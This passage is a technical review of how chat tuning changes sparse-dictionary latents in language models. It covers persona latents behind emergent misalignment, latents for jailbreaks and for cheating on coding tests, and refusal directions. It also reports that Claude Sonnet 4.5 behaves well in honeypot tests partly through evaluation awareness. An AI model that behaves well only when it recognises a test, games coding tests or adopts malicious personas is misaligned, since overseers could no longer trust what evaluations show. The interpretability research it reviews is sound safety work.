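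Minder and colleagues found that activations have larger norms in Gemma 2 2B's chat version than in its base version, and they interpret this as a sign that the chat model amplifies the representations the two models share. Because of this overall growth, almost any shared latent will look strengthened, even one that has grown only as much as the rest.

Uniform growth in activations has little direct effect on the model. Gemma, like most current language models, rescales each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it, so if chat tuning multiplied every activation at one point by 1.3, the next layer would receive the same input as before. The growth would still have an indirect effect, because each layer adds its update to the running sum, and an update of a given size changes the direction of a longer vector less.

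If chat tuning increases the norm of a model's activations, a dictionary latent can appear strengthened unless researchers rescale the activations. The latent can fire more strongly, and it can also fire on more tokens, because in some dictionaries a latent fires only above a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.2 and the latent's input on some token is 1.0 in the base model. If growth in norm raises that input by 30%, to 1.3, the latent fires on a token where it did not fire before.

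The simplest correction is to divide each model's activations by their average length. Suppose the average is 100 in the base model and 130 in the chat model. A latent whose contribution rises from 2 to 2.6 is then 0.02 in both models, so it counts as unchanged. One that rises from 2 to 2.2 falls from 0.02 to about 0.017, so it counts as weakened.

This correction is misleading if the growth comes from only a few latents. Suppose a base activation has a component of 60 along one latent's direction and 80 at right angles to it, for a total length of 100. If chat tuning raises only the 60, to 102.5, the length becomes 130. The correction then divides everything by 1.3, which reduces the strengthened latent to 78.8 and the rest to 61.5. The latent's true increase of 71% now looks like 31%, and the rest appears to have weakened by 23%, though it didn't change. This could easily happen in a model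 like Qwen2.5 7B, where Delisle and Tan found that one direction holds nearly all the variance.

Dividing by the median change across shared latents would be safer, since a few large increases barely move a median. But any such correction also removes a general increase across latents, so it makes sense to report both raw and corrected figures.

### The toxic persona latent

Much of the best evidence on strengthened latents comes from chat models that researchers trained further on harmful data. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers looked for latents that could explain this effect.

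They trained the dictionary on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then applied it to the chat model and to copies of the chat model that they had fine-tuned on good or bad advice. The activation shift compares the chat model with these copies, so it measures the effect of the further fine-tuning and does not directly measure how chat tuning changed the base model.

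The advice covered eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. The team ran the models on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens outside the system message. They then ranked the latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models. They steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000 latents by adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the model's activation at every token. They kept the ten latents that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

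The strongest was latent 10, which the team calls the "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text, it fires mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat conversations, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

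Adding the direction shows that it can produce the behaviour, and subtracting it suggests that the fine-tuned models depend on it. However, the team chose the steering strength that gave the largest effect without incoherence, not one that matched how much fine-tuning had raised the latent. We therefore can't tell from these tests how much of the misalignment the measured increase would cause on its own.

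The size of a latent's increase was a poor predictor of its effect. None of the nine latents that rose more than the toxic persona made the final ten, but latents 340, 401 and 573, which rose less, did. The ten latents, many of which relate to sarcasm, affect behaviour in different ways. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire could produce them.

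Latent 10 did much better as a sign of misalignment. Its shift perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones across advice and code. It already fired substantially more when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Clear misalignment appeared only once 25% to 75% of the examples were bad, depending on the domain. Models fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests also scored 0%, but latent 10 fired more in them than in a baseline, and they were more deceptive on other tests.

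The OpenAI team suggest that the base model learns many personas from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. When the training examples contain bad advice, strengthening a malicious persona lowers the loss by making such advice more likely. The persona also brings many other behaviours, so the model becomes misaligned more broadly. The latent's role in pretraining text fits this account well. However, a base dictionary can easily miss new latents, so fine-tuning may also have created some.

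The team also caution that this was an easy case, because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, the bad behaviour was obvious, and they knew what they were looking for. They suggest that longer training might need other tools, such as crosscoders. In a partial check, they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that bring out misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100.

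### Subtracting a benign fine-tune

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice also gets extra practice with medical topics and with the style of the examples. Comparing it with the original chat model mixes these effects with the effect of the advice being bad. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, separate them by fine-tuning two copies of the same chat model, one on harmful answers and one on good answers from the same domain. Their activation shift is

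Δ = Z(misaligned) − Z(benign)

on the same 44 prompts that the OpenAI team used. Changes common to both copies cancel out, including any general growth in activation norms.

Because of the subtraction, a latent can also have a negative shift even if harmful fine-tuning raised its mean. Suppose the mean is 1.0 in the original chat model, 1.5 after benign fine-tuning and 1.2 after harmful fine-tuning. The shift is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the latent counts as suppressed, even though its mean rose from 1.0 to 1.2. Finding out whether harmful fine-tuning lowered a latent requires a comparison with the original model too.

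Vetter and colleagues studied the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, using fine-tuning data on medicine, law and security. Only 7% to 27% of the latents shifted at all, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total shift. For each domain, they listed the 200 latents that increased most and the 200 that decreased most.

Most of these latents had no obvious connection with misalignment and represented things like conversation structure or particular tokens. Among the rest, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay increased in all four models, while those for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant decreased. This pattern was clearest in the middle layers.

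They then chose 25 to 39 promising latents per model and steered with each. About 20% of them made an aligned model misaligned but still coherent. The most effective, in Gemma 3 27B, fires on attempts to put the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% for the harmful fine-tunes. Ranked by how much it had increased, this latent was only 87th for law, 92nd for security and 120th for medicine.

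Across the four models, the size of the shift did not correlate with the effect of steering. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 latents picked at random from the most shifted ones. The best coherent misalignment rate for these latents averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the latents chosen by meaning. A large increase therefore helps narrow down the candidates, but most latents with large increases do little to produce misalignment.

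The decreases also mattered. Adding back a suppressed latent made misaligned models behave much better, as these results for the medical fine-tunes show.

| Chat model | Suppressed latent | Misaligned answers before steering | After adding it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims about the assistant's role | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety and consent warnings | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

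The benefit usually carried over to the other domains, though security was harder to fix. This is some of the most direct evidence that weakened latents can affect behaviour. It doesn't show that the weakening caused the misalignment, because the steering strength again had no fixed relation to the size of the decrease. Raising each latent exactly to its level in the benign model would be a better test.

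#### A possible loss of range

Harmful fine-tuning may do more than change a few persona latents. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that it also damages the model's ability to represent different characters. They asked chat models to answer questionnaires while playing 100 personas. In GPT-4o, 19% of answers were at either end of the scale before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. Repeated answers by the same persona also became less consistent, though much of this happened with secure code as well.

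They found a matching change inside Qwen3-235B. Using 1,000 persona prompts, they calculated how many directions the activations effectively varied along. This number was lower after training on insecure code than in the original chat model or the secure-code version, most clearly in the final layers. The analysis used no dictionary, so it doesn't identify any weakened latents. But it suggests a change that wouldn't show up in the activation shift. If a latent fires at 4 for half the personas and 0 for the others, and fine-tuning makes it fire at 2 for all of them, its average stays at 2 and its shift is 0, even though it no longer distinguishes between the personas.

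### Claude Sonnet 4.5 during post-training

The comparisons so far start with a finished chat model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* instead tracks latents during post-training by comparing an early snapshot of the model with the final version. The early snapshot could already act as an assistant in Anthropic's tests, so this comparison probably covers only the later part of chat tuning.

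Some of the misalignment tests were honeypots, invented scenarios in which the model could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Four latents that increased on the misalignment tests were labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Anthropic suspected that these latents contribute to evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. This would make good behaviour harder to interpret, since the model might behave well only because it recognises the test.

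To check, Anthropic steered the final model away from these four latents and from ten other directions related to fiction, simulation or testing. Six of the ten were also dictionary latents, and the other four were differences between the activations on pairs of prompts. Without steering, the model never misbehaved in 100 honeypots, and in over 80% of them it said it seemed to be in a test. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. It also sometimes led to misbehaviour, in 5% or less of the honeypots for most directions and up to 8% or 9% for others. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength produced no misbehaviour.

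The effect depended heavily on the test. Misbehaviour rose from zero to only a few per cent in scenarios about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

The strengthened latent most clearly linked to behaviour is one for "fake or suspicious content". It became more active on honeypots during training, and steering the model away from it made several kinds of bad behaviour more common in a separate set of automated audits. Anthropic conclude that this increased activity is probably partly responsible for the model's better behaviour on such tests.

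Greater evaluation awareness is unlikely to be the main reason the final model behaved better. When Anthropic repeated the steering on the early snapshot, misbehaviour increased much more than in the final model. The final model therefore behaved better even when both had reduced evaluation awareness, which suggests that training had also improved it in other ways. Anthropic also checked whether the four latents could predict the early snapshot's behaviour without steering. Among 1,000 responses to the honeypots, the latents' firing only weakly distinguished good behaviour from bad when the model didn't mention a test.

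Other latents decreased. On honeypots, the most notable decreases were in a latent for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI personas and a latent for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic interprets these decreases as a sign of better alignment. On prompts that ask for the model's opinions, a latent for AI self-reflection decreased the most, so training may also have made the model less inclined to reflect on itself.

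#### Emotion concepts in the base and post-trained models

Another comparison, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, starts from the base model but covers emotion concepts and doesn't use dictionary latents. Each emotion has a direction computed from activations on made-up stories. An emotion's score is the cosine between its direction and the model's activation just before the assistant's reply. A cosine ignores the activation's length, so general growth in norms can't explain the changes in score.

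Post-training raised the readings for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad, and lowered them for playful, exuberant, spiteful, enthusiastic and obstinate. The overall pattern stayed largely the same as in the base model. The two models' readings had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones.

The changes were similar for both kinds of prompt (correlation 0.90), though somewhat larger on the challenging ones. This looks more like adding a roughly constant amount to each emotion than multiplying what was already there. If post-training had increased sadness by 50%, the change should have been much larger on sad prompts than on neutral ones.

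The comparison assumes that each direction represents the same concept in both models. If chat tuning rotated a concept's direction, the concept would look weakened, as it would with a frozen dictionary.

### Weakened, silent and bypassed latents

A concept can also lose its influence without disappearing from the model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues used preference tuning to make GPT-2 medium produce less toxic text, then examined vectors in its feed-forward layers that promote toxic words. Training had barely changed these vectors but had moved the model's activations away from the region that triggers them. When the researchers made the vectors easier to trigger, the toxicity returned.

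Lee and colleagues describe the toxic capability as bypassed. The vectors behind it are triggered less after tuning. They belong to the network's own neurons, not to a dictionary, but a latent that changed in the same way would count as weakened, and its activation shift would be negative.

"Bypassed" could also describe a latent that fires as strongly as before but no longer affects the output, because later layers have stopped responding to it. This is changed use, which only an intervention can detect, since the activation shift would be zero. The two cases suggest different risks of toxicity returning. If the old vectors have only stopped firing, an unusual prompt might trigger them again, whereas triggering a latent that later layers no longer respond to would do nothing unless those layers changed too.

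Researchers have paid much less attention to weakened latents than to new or strengthened ones. Minder and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work on Gemma 2 2B, which focused on chat-only latents and left base-only and shared ones "relatively unexplored". The OpenAI team ranked latents only by how much they increased. Anthropic and Vetter et al. looked at decreases, but neither compared a base model with its chat version.

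The usual measures also make weakening harder to find. A latent's mean firing value can't go below zero, so it can't fall by more than its original mean. If a latent fires at 2 on one token in 10,000, its mean is 0.0002, and that is the most it can lose even if chat tuning stops it firing altogether. A common latent whose mean falls by 1% from 2 loses 0.02, a hundred times as much. A list of the 200 largest decreases will therefore tend to leave out rare latents, even those that no longer fire. Ranking by the proportion lost would help if the texts include enough examples on which the latent originally fired, but prompts written to test a chat assistant may contain very few.

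Chat models' longer activations make weakened latents harder to find with crosscoders. Suppose the chat model's activations are 30% longer overall, and one latent has fallen to a fifth of its original strength relative to the rest. Its chat norm is then 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26 times its base norm, which gives a relative norm difference of 0.13, just outside the base-only band that ends at 0.1. Without the overall growth, it would be exactly 0.1. An L1 penalty has the opposite bias, because it can shrink a small chat norm to zero and make a weakened latent look base-only.

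Latent Scaling could help separate these cases if researchers swapped the roles of the two models. They would take a base-only latent's firing values and its direction in the base model, then measure how much of the latent remains in the chat model's activations. Minder and colleagues applied the method to chat-only latents, so it is unclear how many of the 1,437 base-only latents in their L1 crosscoder are actually missing from the chat model.

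## Latents that fire in different contexts after chat tuning

Chat tuning can also cause a context shift, a change in which inputs make a latent fire. The latent's mean firing value may stay the same, so correlation is a better measure. With a frozen dictionary, a latent has one firing value per token in the base model and one in the chat model, and researchers can correlate the two series. If chat tuning changes only the latent's strength, for example by tripling every firing value, the correlation is still 1. For the invented refusal latent, whose values on stories and harmful requests swap, the correlation over an equal mix of the two is −1.

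A low correlation shows that a latent's firing pattern changed, but not what the old and new contexts are. Identifying them requires comparing the latent's firing across labelled groups of text. Most of the large-scale evidence comes from a quicker method, which compares, token by token, which latents fire in each model.

### The feature-drift argument

Galichin and colleagues argue that chat tuning adds few new features and mostly changes the contexts in which existing ones fire and how strongly they fire. They call both kinds of change feature drift.

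Dictionaries trained on base models transfer well to chat models. To test whether this is because the two models' activations are nearly the same, researchers ran 10 million tokens of web text through the base and chat versions of six models and compared the activations token by token. The cosine similarity was below 0.9 for 13.0% of tokens in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers (medians across the models). The researchers concluded that, at least on these tokens, similarity can't be the reason the dictionary works.

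The next premise is that the dictionary still works on exactly these tokens. Their measure is the explained ratio:

ER = MSE(x_chat, SAE(x_chat)) / MSE(x_chat, x_base)

MSE is the mean squared error, x_base and x_chat are the two models' activations on the same token, and SAE(x_chat) is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation. A ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

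The last premise is that different latents do the work in the two models. If F_base and F_chat are the sets of latents that fire on a token in each model, the intersection ratio is

IR = |F_base ∩ F_chat| / |F_base ∪ F_chat|

The overlap is 1 if the same latents fire and 0 if none are shared. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across models and layers. A low value could also mean that the dictionary represents the chat activation badly, using more or less arbitrary latents. Galichin and colleagues rule this out because the dictionary transfers well to the chat model, and they conclude that chat tuning has reallocated existing features.

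The intersection ratio is easier to interpret as a number of latents. These dictionaries allow 100 active latents per token. If both models use all 100 and have m in common, the union contains 200 − m, so

IR = m / (200 − m), or m = 200 × IR / (1 + IR)

A ratio of 0.1 therefore means about 18 shared latents, 0.3 means about 46, and 0.5 means about 67. On the tokens tested, between a third and four fifths of the active latents differ.

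### What the two ratios leave open

The explained ratio is an easier test to pass than it looks. If two vectors have a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is more than 19% of either vector's squared length, since 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Galichin and colleagues select such tokens, which guarantees a large denominator. If a dictionary's squared error is 10% of the chat activation's squared length, its explained ratio is below 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53, whatever chat tuning did to the model. Much of this result follows from the dictionary reconstructing activations reasonably well.

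Chat tuning could also have added new directions even if the ratio is 0.5, because the remaining error is still half as large as the whole difference between the two models' activations. A more direct test would be to encode the two activations separately and measure how much of x_chat − x_base the dictionary recovers.

The evidence against bad representation has a similar gap. Moving from the base to the chat model added 2 to 3 percentage points of unexplained variance on average across all tokens. That small average is compatible with a large loss on the tokens that diverge strongly. If these are about 15% of tokens and account for the whole increase, their unexplained variance would rise by an average of 13 to 20 points. This calculation is rough because the transfer test used conversations and the intersection ratio used web text.

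Those tokens are also unrepresentative, because Galichin and colleagues selected them for the difference between the two activations. The range of 0.1 to 0.5 therefore describes the tokens where chat tuning changed the model most, and doesn't show that chat tuning replaces half the active latents on a typical token. The ratio is probably higher on the other 83% to 87% of tokens.

### How easily the set of active latents changes

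The most serious objection is that a small change in the activation can change the sparse code a lot. The TopK rule keeps the 100 highest-scoring latents. If the 100th scores 1.00 and the 101st scores 0.99, a tiny disturbance can swap them. The intersection ratio counts this swap as much as any other, though it barely affects the reconstruction.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often latents stop firing when someone rewords a text. In a dictionary for GPT-2 with 128 active latents, those closest to the cutoff stopped firing on the paraphrase 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it only 0.6% of the time. One latent fell from 128th place, just inside the cutoff, to 155th, although the paraphrase kept the meaning of the sentence.

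The number of active latents affected stability under paraphrase more than the size of the dictionary did. Among rare latents, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, Huang and colleagues found that 64.5% kept firing on the paraphrase when 32 latents were active, but only 49.7% did when 128 were active. The dictionaries in the feature-drift work allow 100 active latents, which is closer to the less stable setting. Huang and colleagues also tested one of the models from that work, Gemma 2 9B, using a dictionary of the same size (65,536 latents) but with 64 active, and 64.7% of rare latents kept firing. If the same share of all latents kept firing and others replaced the rest, the intersection ratio would be about 0.48. The true figure is probably higher, because common latents are much more stable (at least 95% kept firing in GPT-2). Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text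 before encoding them, so single tokens may behave differently.

The problem also occurs outside TopK dictionaries. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) used a dictionary for Gemma 3 270M that doesn't fix the number of active latents. They compared the latents that fire on a noun such as "shovel" with those that fire on the same noun after one to five adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Typically, 20% to 60% of the original latents stopped firing when adjectives were added, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. If a new latent replaced each one that stopped, the intersection ratio would be between 0.67 and 0.25.

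*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) offers a rough scale for judging such numbers. Karne varied the wording, language or script of 300 sentences and compared the latents that fired on the final token in Gemma 3 27B. The measure is the same as the intersection ratio, averaged over all layers.

| Pair of texts, both run through Gemma 3 27B | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and in Latin script | 0.73 |
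| English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Serbian sentence and its Russian version | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

On this scale, switching from the base to the chat model changes the active latents on the selected tokens at least as much as translating a sentence from Serbian to Russian. At the low end of the overlap range, it changes them about as much as replacing the sentence with an unrelated one. This is some evidence for feature drift, but the comparison is loose. Karne's dictionaries have only 10 to 20 active latents per token, and the results of Huang and colleagues suggest that overlap would be lower with 100. Karne also averaged over all the sentences, not just those that changed most.

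#### Changing the weights without teaching anything

These experiments change the text and keep the model the same. For chat tuning, it would be more useful to know how much the active latents change when the text stays the same and the model's weights change for a reason unrelated to chat. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) comes close to testing this by quantizing Gemma 2 2B, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits, a common way to save memory. Duan ran the original and quantized models on the same 500,000 tokens and encoded both models' activations with one frozen dictionary of 16,384 latents. For the 7,144 latents that fired on more than one token in a thousand, Duan measured each latent's correlation between the two models.

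| Bits per weight | Mean correlation | Latents above 0.9 | Latents below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.966 | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | 0.943 | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.891 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.764 | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.494 | 12.4% | 54.7% |

After rounding to 6 bits, the model predicted text about as well as before. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rose by 4% on one evaluation and fell by 3.5% on another. But for nearly half the latents, the correlation between firing before and after rounding was 0.9 or below. Rounding involves no training, so correlations can fall this far without any meaningful change in the contexts where latents fire. These changes were fairly mild, since no correlation fell below 0.5 and a true swap of contexts would make it negative.

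The damage was also predictable from a latent's highest firing value in the original model. When Duan sorted the latents by this value, 92% of those in the top quarter stayed above 0.9 at 6 bits, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Removing the smallest weights, a very different way to compress a model, damaged mostly the same latents, so some latents seem to be fragile under almost any disturbance. This suggests a check on feature drift. If the latents that chat tuning seems to reallocate are mostly the ones that rounding also disturbs, the evidence for a context shift is weak.

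### Similar activations, different latents

Chopra reports an even sharper contrast between activations and latents. The starting model was the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, so the study compares a chat model with further fine-tunes of it, not with its base model. Chopra fine-tuned four copies, each on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three used 2,000 examples and the last used 50. Chopra encoded the activations from before and after fine-tuning with a frozen dictionary of 262,144 latents made for the starting model. The table gives the results for layer 22 of 26.

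| Task | Cosine between activations | Cosine between firing values |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Earlier layers changed less. After MultiNLI tuning, the cosine between firing values was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.830 at layer 13. At layer 22, the cosine between firing values fell from 0.740 to 0.557 between 400 and 2,000 training examples, while the cosine between activations fell only from 0.971 to 0.960.

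Chopra interprets this as semantic change that isn't visible in the raw activations. The objection to the intersection ratio applies here too, because Chopra didn't test how far the firing values would move under an unrelated disturbance of the same size. The objection is slightly weaker here, since swaps among the weakest-firing latents have less effect on the cosine between firing values.

The high cosine between activations may be misleading, because activations in a language model often share a large component across all tokens. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 25, of which 24 comes from this shared component and 1 from the part specific to the token. If fine-tuning replaced the specific part with one of the same length at right angles to it, the cosine would still be 24 / 25 = 0.96. The encoder subtracts a constant vector from each activation before computing firing values,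 which probably removes much of the shared component, so the firing values can reveal a change that the raw cosine can't. Subtracting the average activation before taking the cosine would show whether what the model represents changed a little or a lot.

Chopra also looked at which latents fine-tuning switched on or off. The method flags unusual directions of change, then lists the ten latents that each direction flips most often. For safety training on WildJailbreak, it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, giving 30 affected latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. Because these counts depend only on the number of flagged directions, they don't support Chopra's conclusion that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disrupts early layers. Judged by the cosine between firing values, safety training changed layer 22 (0.707) much more than layer 7 (0.898), as the other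 tasks did.

Fine-tuning was also found to disturb latents unrelated to the task. After MultiNLI tuning, four of the ten latents listed at layer 22 concerned computer code. This is a small sample, and the result could be either a real side effect of fine-tuning or the general fragility that Duan found.

### A control that would settle the matter

Both results need the same missing comparison: how much the latents change under a disturbance that is just as large but has nothing to do with the training. For each token, one could build an artificial activation that is exactly as far from the base activation as the chat activation is:

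x′ = ‖x_chat‖ (c x̂_base + √(1 − c²) u)

c is the cosine between the two models' activations, x̂_base is the base activation scaled to length 1, and u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. x′ has the same length as the chat activation and the same cosine with the base activation. Ideally, one would first subtract each model's average activation so that the common part doesn't dominate c. Encoding x′ with the base dictionary then gives an intersection ratio to compare with the real one. If the artificial activations also gave ratios of 0.1 to 0.5, the low real ratios would not be evidence of anything specific to chat tuning. If they gave 0.8, most of the change would need another explanation.

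Random noise would probably be too lenient a choice for u. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) found that distorting an image moved its sparse code more than adding random noise did, for the same size of change in the input. One alternative is to take u from the difference between the chat and base activations on some other token. Another is to round the base model's weights until its activations have moved as far as the chat model's. The most convincing control would be a copy of the base model trained for equally long on more web text, because it would go through the same kind of optimisation without the conversations used in chat tuning.

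Weighting the overlap by firing value would also help. The weighted overlap takes the smaller of each latent's values in the two models, sums these, and divides by the sum of the larger values. Suppose 100 latents are active in each model. 40 of them fire at 1 in both, and the other 60 fire at 0.1 and are replaced after tuning by 60 different latents that also fire at 0.1. The unweighted ratio of intersection to union is 40 / 160 = 0.25. The weighted ratio is 40 / (40 + 6 + 6), or about 0.77, which better reflects how little has changed.

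Even with these controls, a low ratio wouldn't prove a context shift, because rotation can also lower it in a frozen dictionary.

Averaging over many tokens also reduces the problem, because random swaps near the cutoff mostly cancel out while systematic shifts do not. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used averages to study Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model that they trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained one dictionary on activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints together, then tracked each latent's mean firing value. Only about ten latents changed substantially. The largest shift in a mean was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27.

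This looks very different from Chopra's result, but the two don't necessarily conflict. Du and colleagues used another model and another kind of training, and an overall mean can stay about the same when a latent gains one context and loses another. Qwen's latents may also be less fragile. When Huang and colleagues ran their paraphrase test on the same Qwen model, 93% to 99% of rare latents survived. The natural compromise is to average separately within each kind of text, as Galichin and colleagues did when studying refusal.

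### Refusal in Gemma 2 2B

Earlier work found that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models. This direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Galichin and colleagues asked whether latents from a base dictionary could rebuild it at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B's chat version, and whether those latents already responded to harmful instructions in the base model.

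They ranked the 65,536 latents twice by how much more each fired on harmful than on harmless instructions, once using the chat model and once using the base model. For each ranking, they found the weighted sum of the top latents' decoder directions, with no negative weights, that was closest to the chat model's refusal direction. The table gives the cosine between each sum and the refusal direction.

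| Latents used | Chosen from chat activations | Chosen from base activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 latents appeared in both the set of 64 chosen using the chat model and the set of 64 chosen using the base model. When Galichin and colleagues intervened on the chat model, the direction built from the chat model's set had a large effect on refusal, much larger than that of the direction built from the base model's set.

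The dictionary was not trained on the chat model, so directions that the base model already used can account for part of refusal. This is good evidence that chat tuning doesn't build refusal entirely from new directions. A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 latents capture only about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51²), and the 64 base-chosen latents capture about 12%. The rest could lie in the dictionary's many other latents or in directions that it lacks.

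The small overlap is the main evidence for a context shift, since it suggests that different latents respond to harmful instructions in the two models. Two random sets of 64 latents out of 65,536 would share 0.06 on average, so an overlap of 5 also shows some continuity. However, the overlap can be small even if no latent went from silent to active, because a latent that drops from 60th to 70th place leaves the list although it has hardly changed. If Galichin and colleagues are right, the chat-chosen latents were mostly inactive on the same harmful instructions in the base model. Reporting their firing values there would test this directly.

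The comparison of cosines also favours the chat-chosen latents, because they were selected using a difference between averages in the chat model and the target is also such a difference. They would probably fit better even if chat tuning had changed refusal in some other way, such as by rotating the direction. A fairer comparison would also measure how well the base-chosen latents rebuild the base model's own difference between harmful and harmless instructions.

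#### The prompt format

Galichin and colleagues also prompted the two models differently. They gave the chat model each instruction inside its chat template and read the activation at the template's last token, just before the model's answer. For the base model, which has no such template, they used the instruction followed by a line break and read the activation there. The comparison therefore varies both the model and the prompt format.

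Subtracting the harmless average removes any effect that the format has equally on all instructions, but not effects that depend on the instruction. The template signals that an assistant is about to reply, which may make the model represent a request as one to refuse. Some latents in either model might then respond to harmful instructions only inside a template, and would look as if chat tuning had shifted them.

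Running both models on both formats would separate the two effects. Gemma's template often breaks the base model, as the 2024 replication of the crosscoder experiment found, so that test is difficult. The chat model, however, can easily handle an instruction followed by a line break. If the same latents responded to harmful instructions in that plain format, the format would not be the explanation.

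#### The dictionary's training text

The number of latents involved in refusal also depends on the text used to train the dictionary. *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda, 2024) makes this point in a case study on the refusal direction. According to Galichin and colleagues' summary of the paper, dictionaries trained on a base model's activations can approximate the refusal direction if the training text focuses on chat.

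This makes sense given how dictionaries learn. Training favors a latent only if it reduces reconstruction error often enough. An assistant declining a request is rare in web text, so a dictionary trained on web text is unlikely to learn a separate latent for it and must represent it by combining latents for related things. Refusals are much more common in conversations, so a dictionary trained on those can learn a dedicated latent.

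The same change in the model could therefore look different in two dictionaries. With a web-text dictionary, like the one in the Gemma case, refusal may appear as dozens of old latents that fire together in a new context. With a dictionary trained on chat, it may appear as a few latents that have become stronger. Neither result is wrong, but the number of context-shifted latents depends partly on the dictionary. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations for the same kind of conversations would better show which directions the base model already had for refusal.

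### How a context shift appears in a crosscoder

A crosscoder tends to split a concept into two exclusive latents, one per model, when chat tuning changes the contexts in which the concept is active. Suppose the concept has strength 1 whenever it is active, and on some token it is active only in the base model. A shared latent that fires at f adds f to both reconstructions, so the squared error is (1 − f)² in the base model and f² in the chat model. The total error is smallest at f = ½, where it is 0.5. A pair of exclusive latents can leave no error at all. On tokens where the concept is active in both models, the pair does as well as the shared latent, with no larger L1 penalty. The pair does use an extra dictionary entry, so the crosscoder should split the concept once such mismatches are common enough.

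If context shifts are the main difference between two models, each shift should add one exclusive latent to each model, so the two counts should be about equal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic consistently found this pattern. In a crosscoder for the base version of a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet-like model and a version fine-tuned to be helpful, the numbers of base-only and chat-only latents were nearly identical. The interpretable exclusive latents were also similar in content, and some in each group fired on text about chatbot behaviour. These results are easier to explain if fine-tuning changed the contexts of existing concepts than if it deleted thousands of concepts and happened to create about as many new ones.

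The researchers tested two other explanations for the equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models. The training data contained many chat transcripts, which might bring out chatbot latents in both models. Without the transcripts, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but the two models still had equal numbers. The method itself might also have produced the equal counts, so they built artificial activations with known numbers of exclusive latents for each model. The crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions, which shows that it can detect an asymmetry.

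Their other toy model suggests context shifts instead. In it, the two artificial models have the same latents, but these fire at different times. Each latent had a set probability of firing in both models together, from 1 (always together) to 0 (independently). Latents with a low probability appeared exclusive to one model, in equal numbers for each. Differences in co-activation are therefore enough to produce the symmetry. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call the toy model crude, but consider this a plausible explanation of at least part of what they saw in real models.

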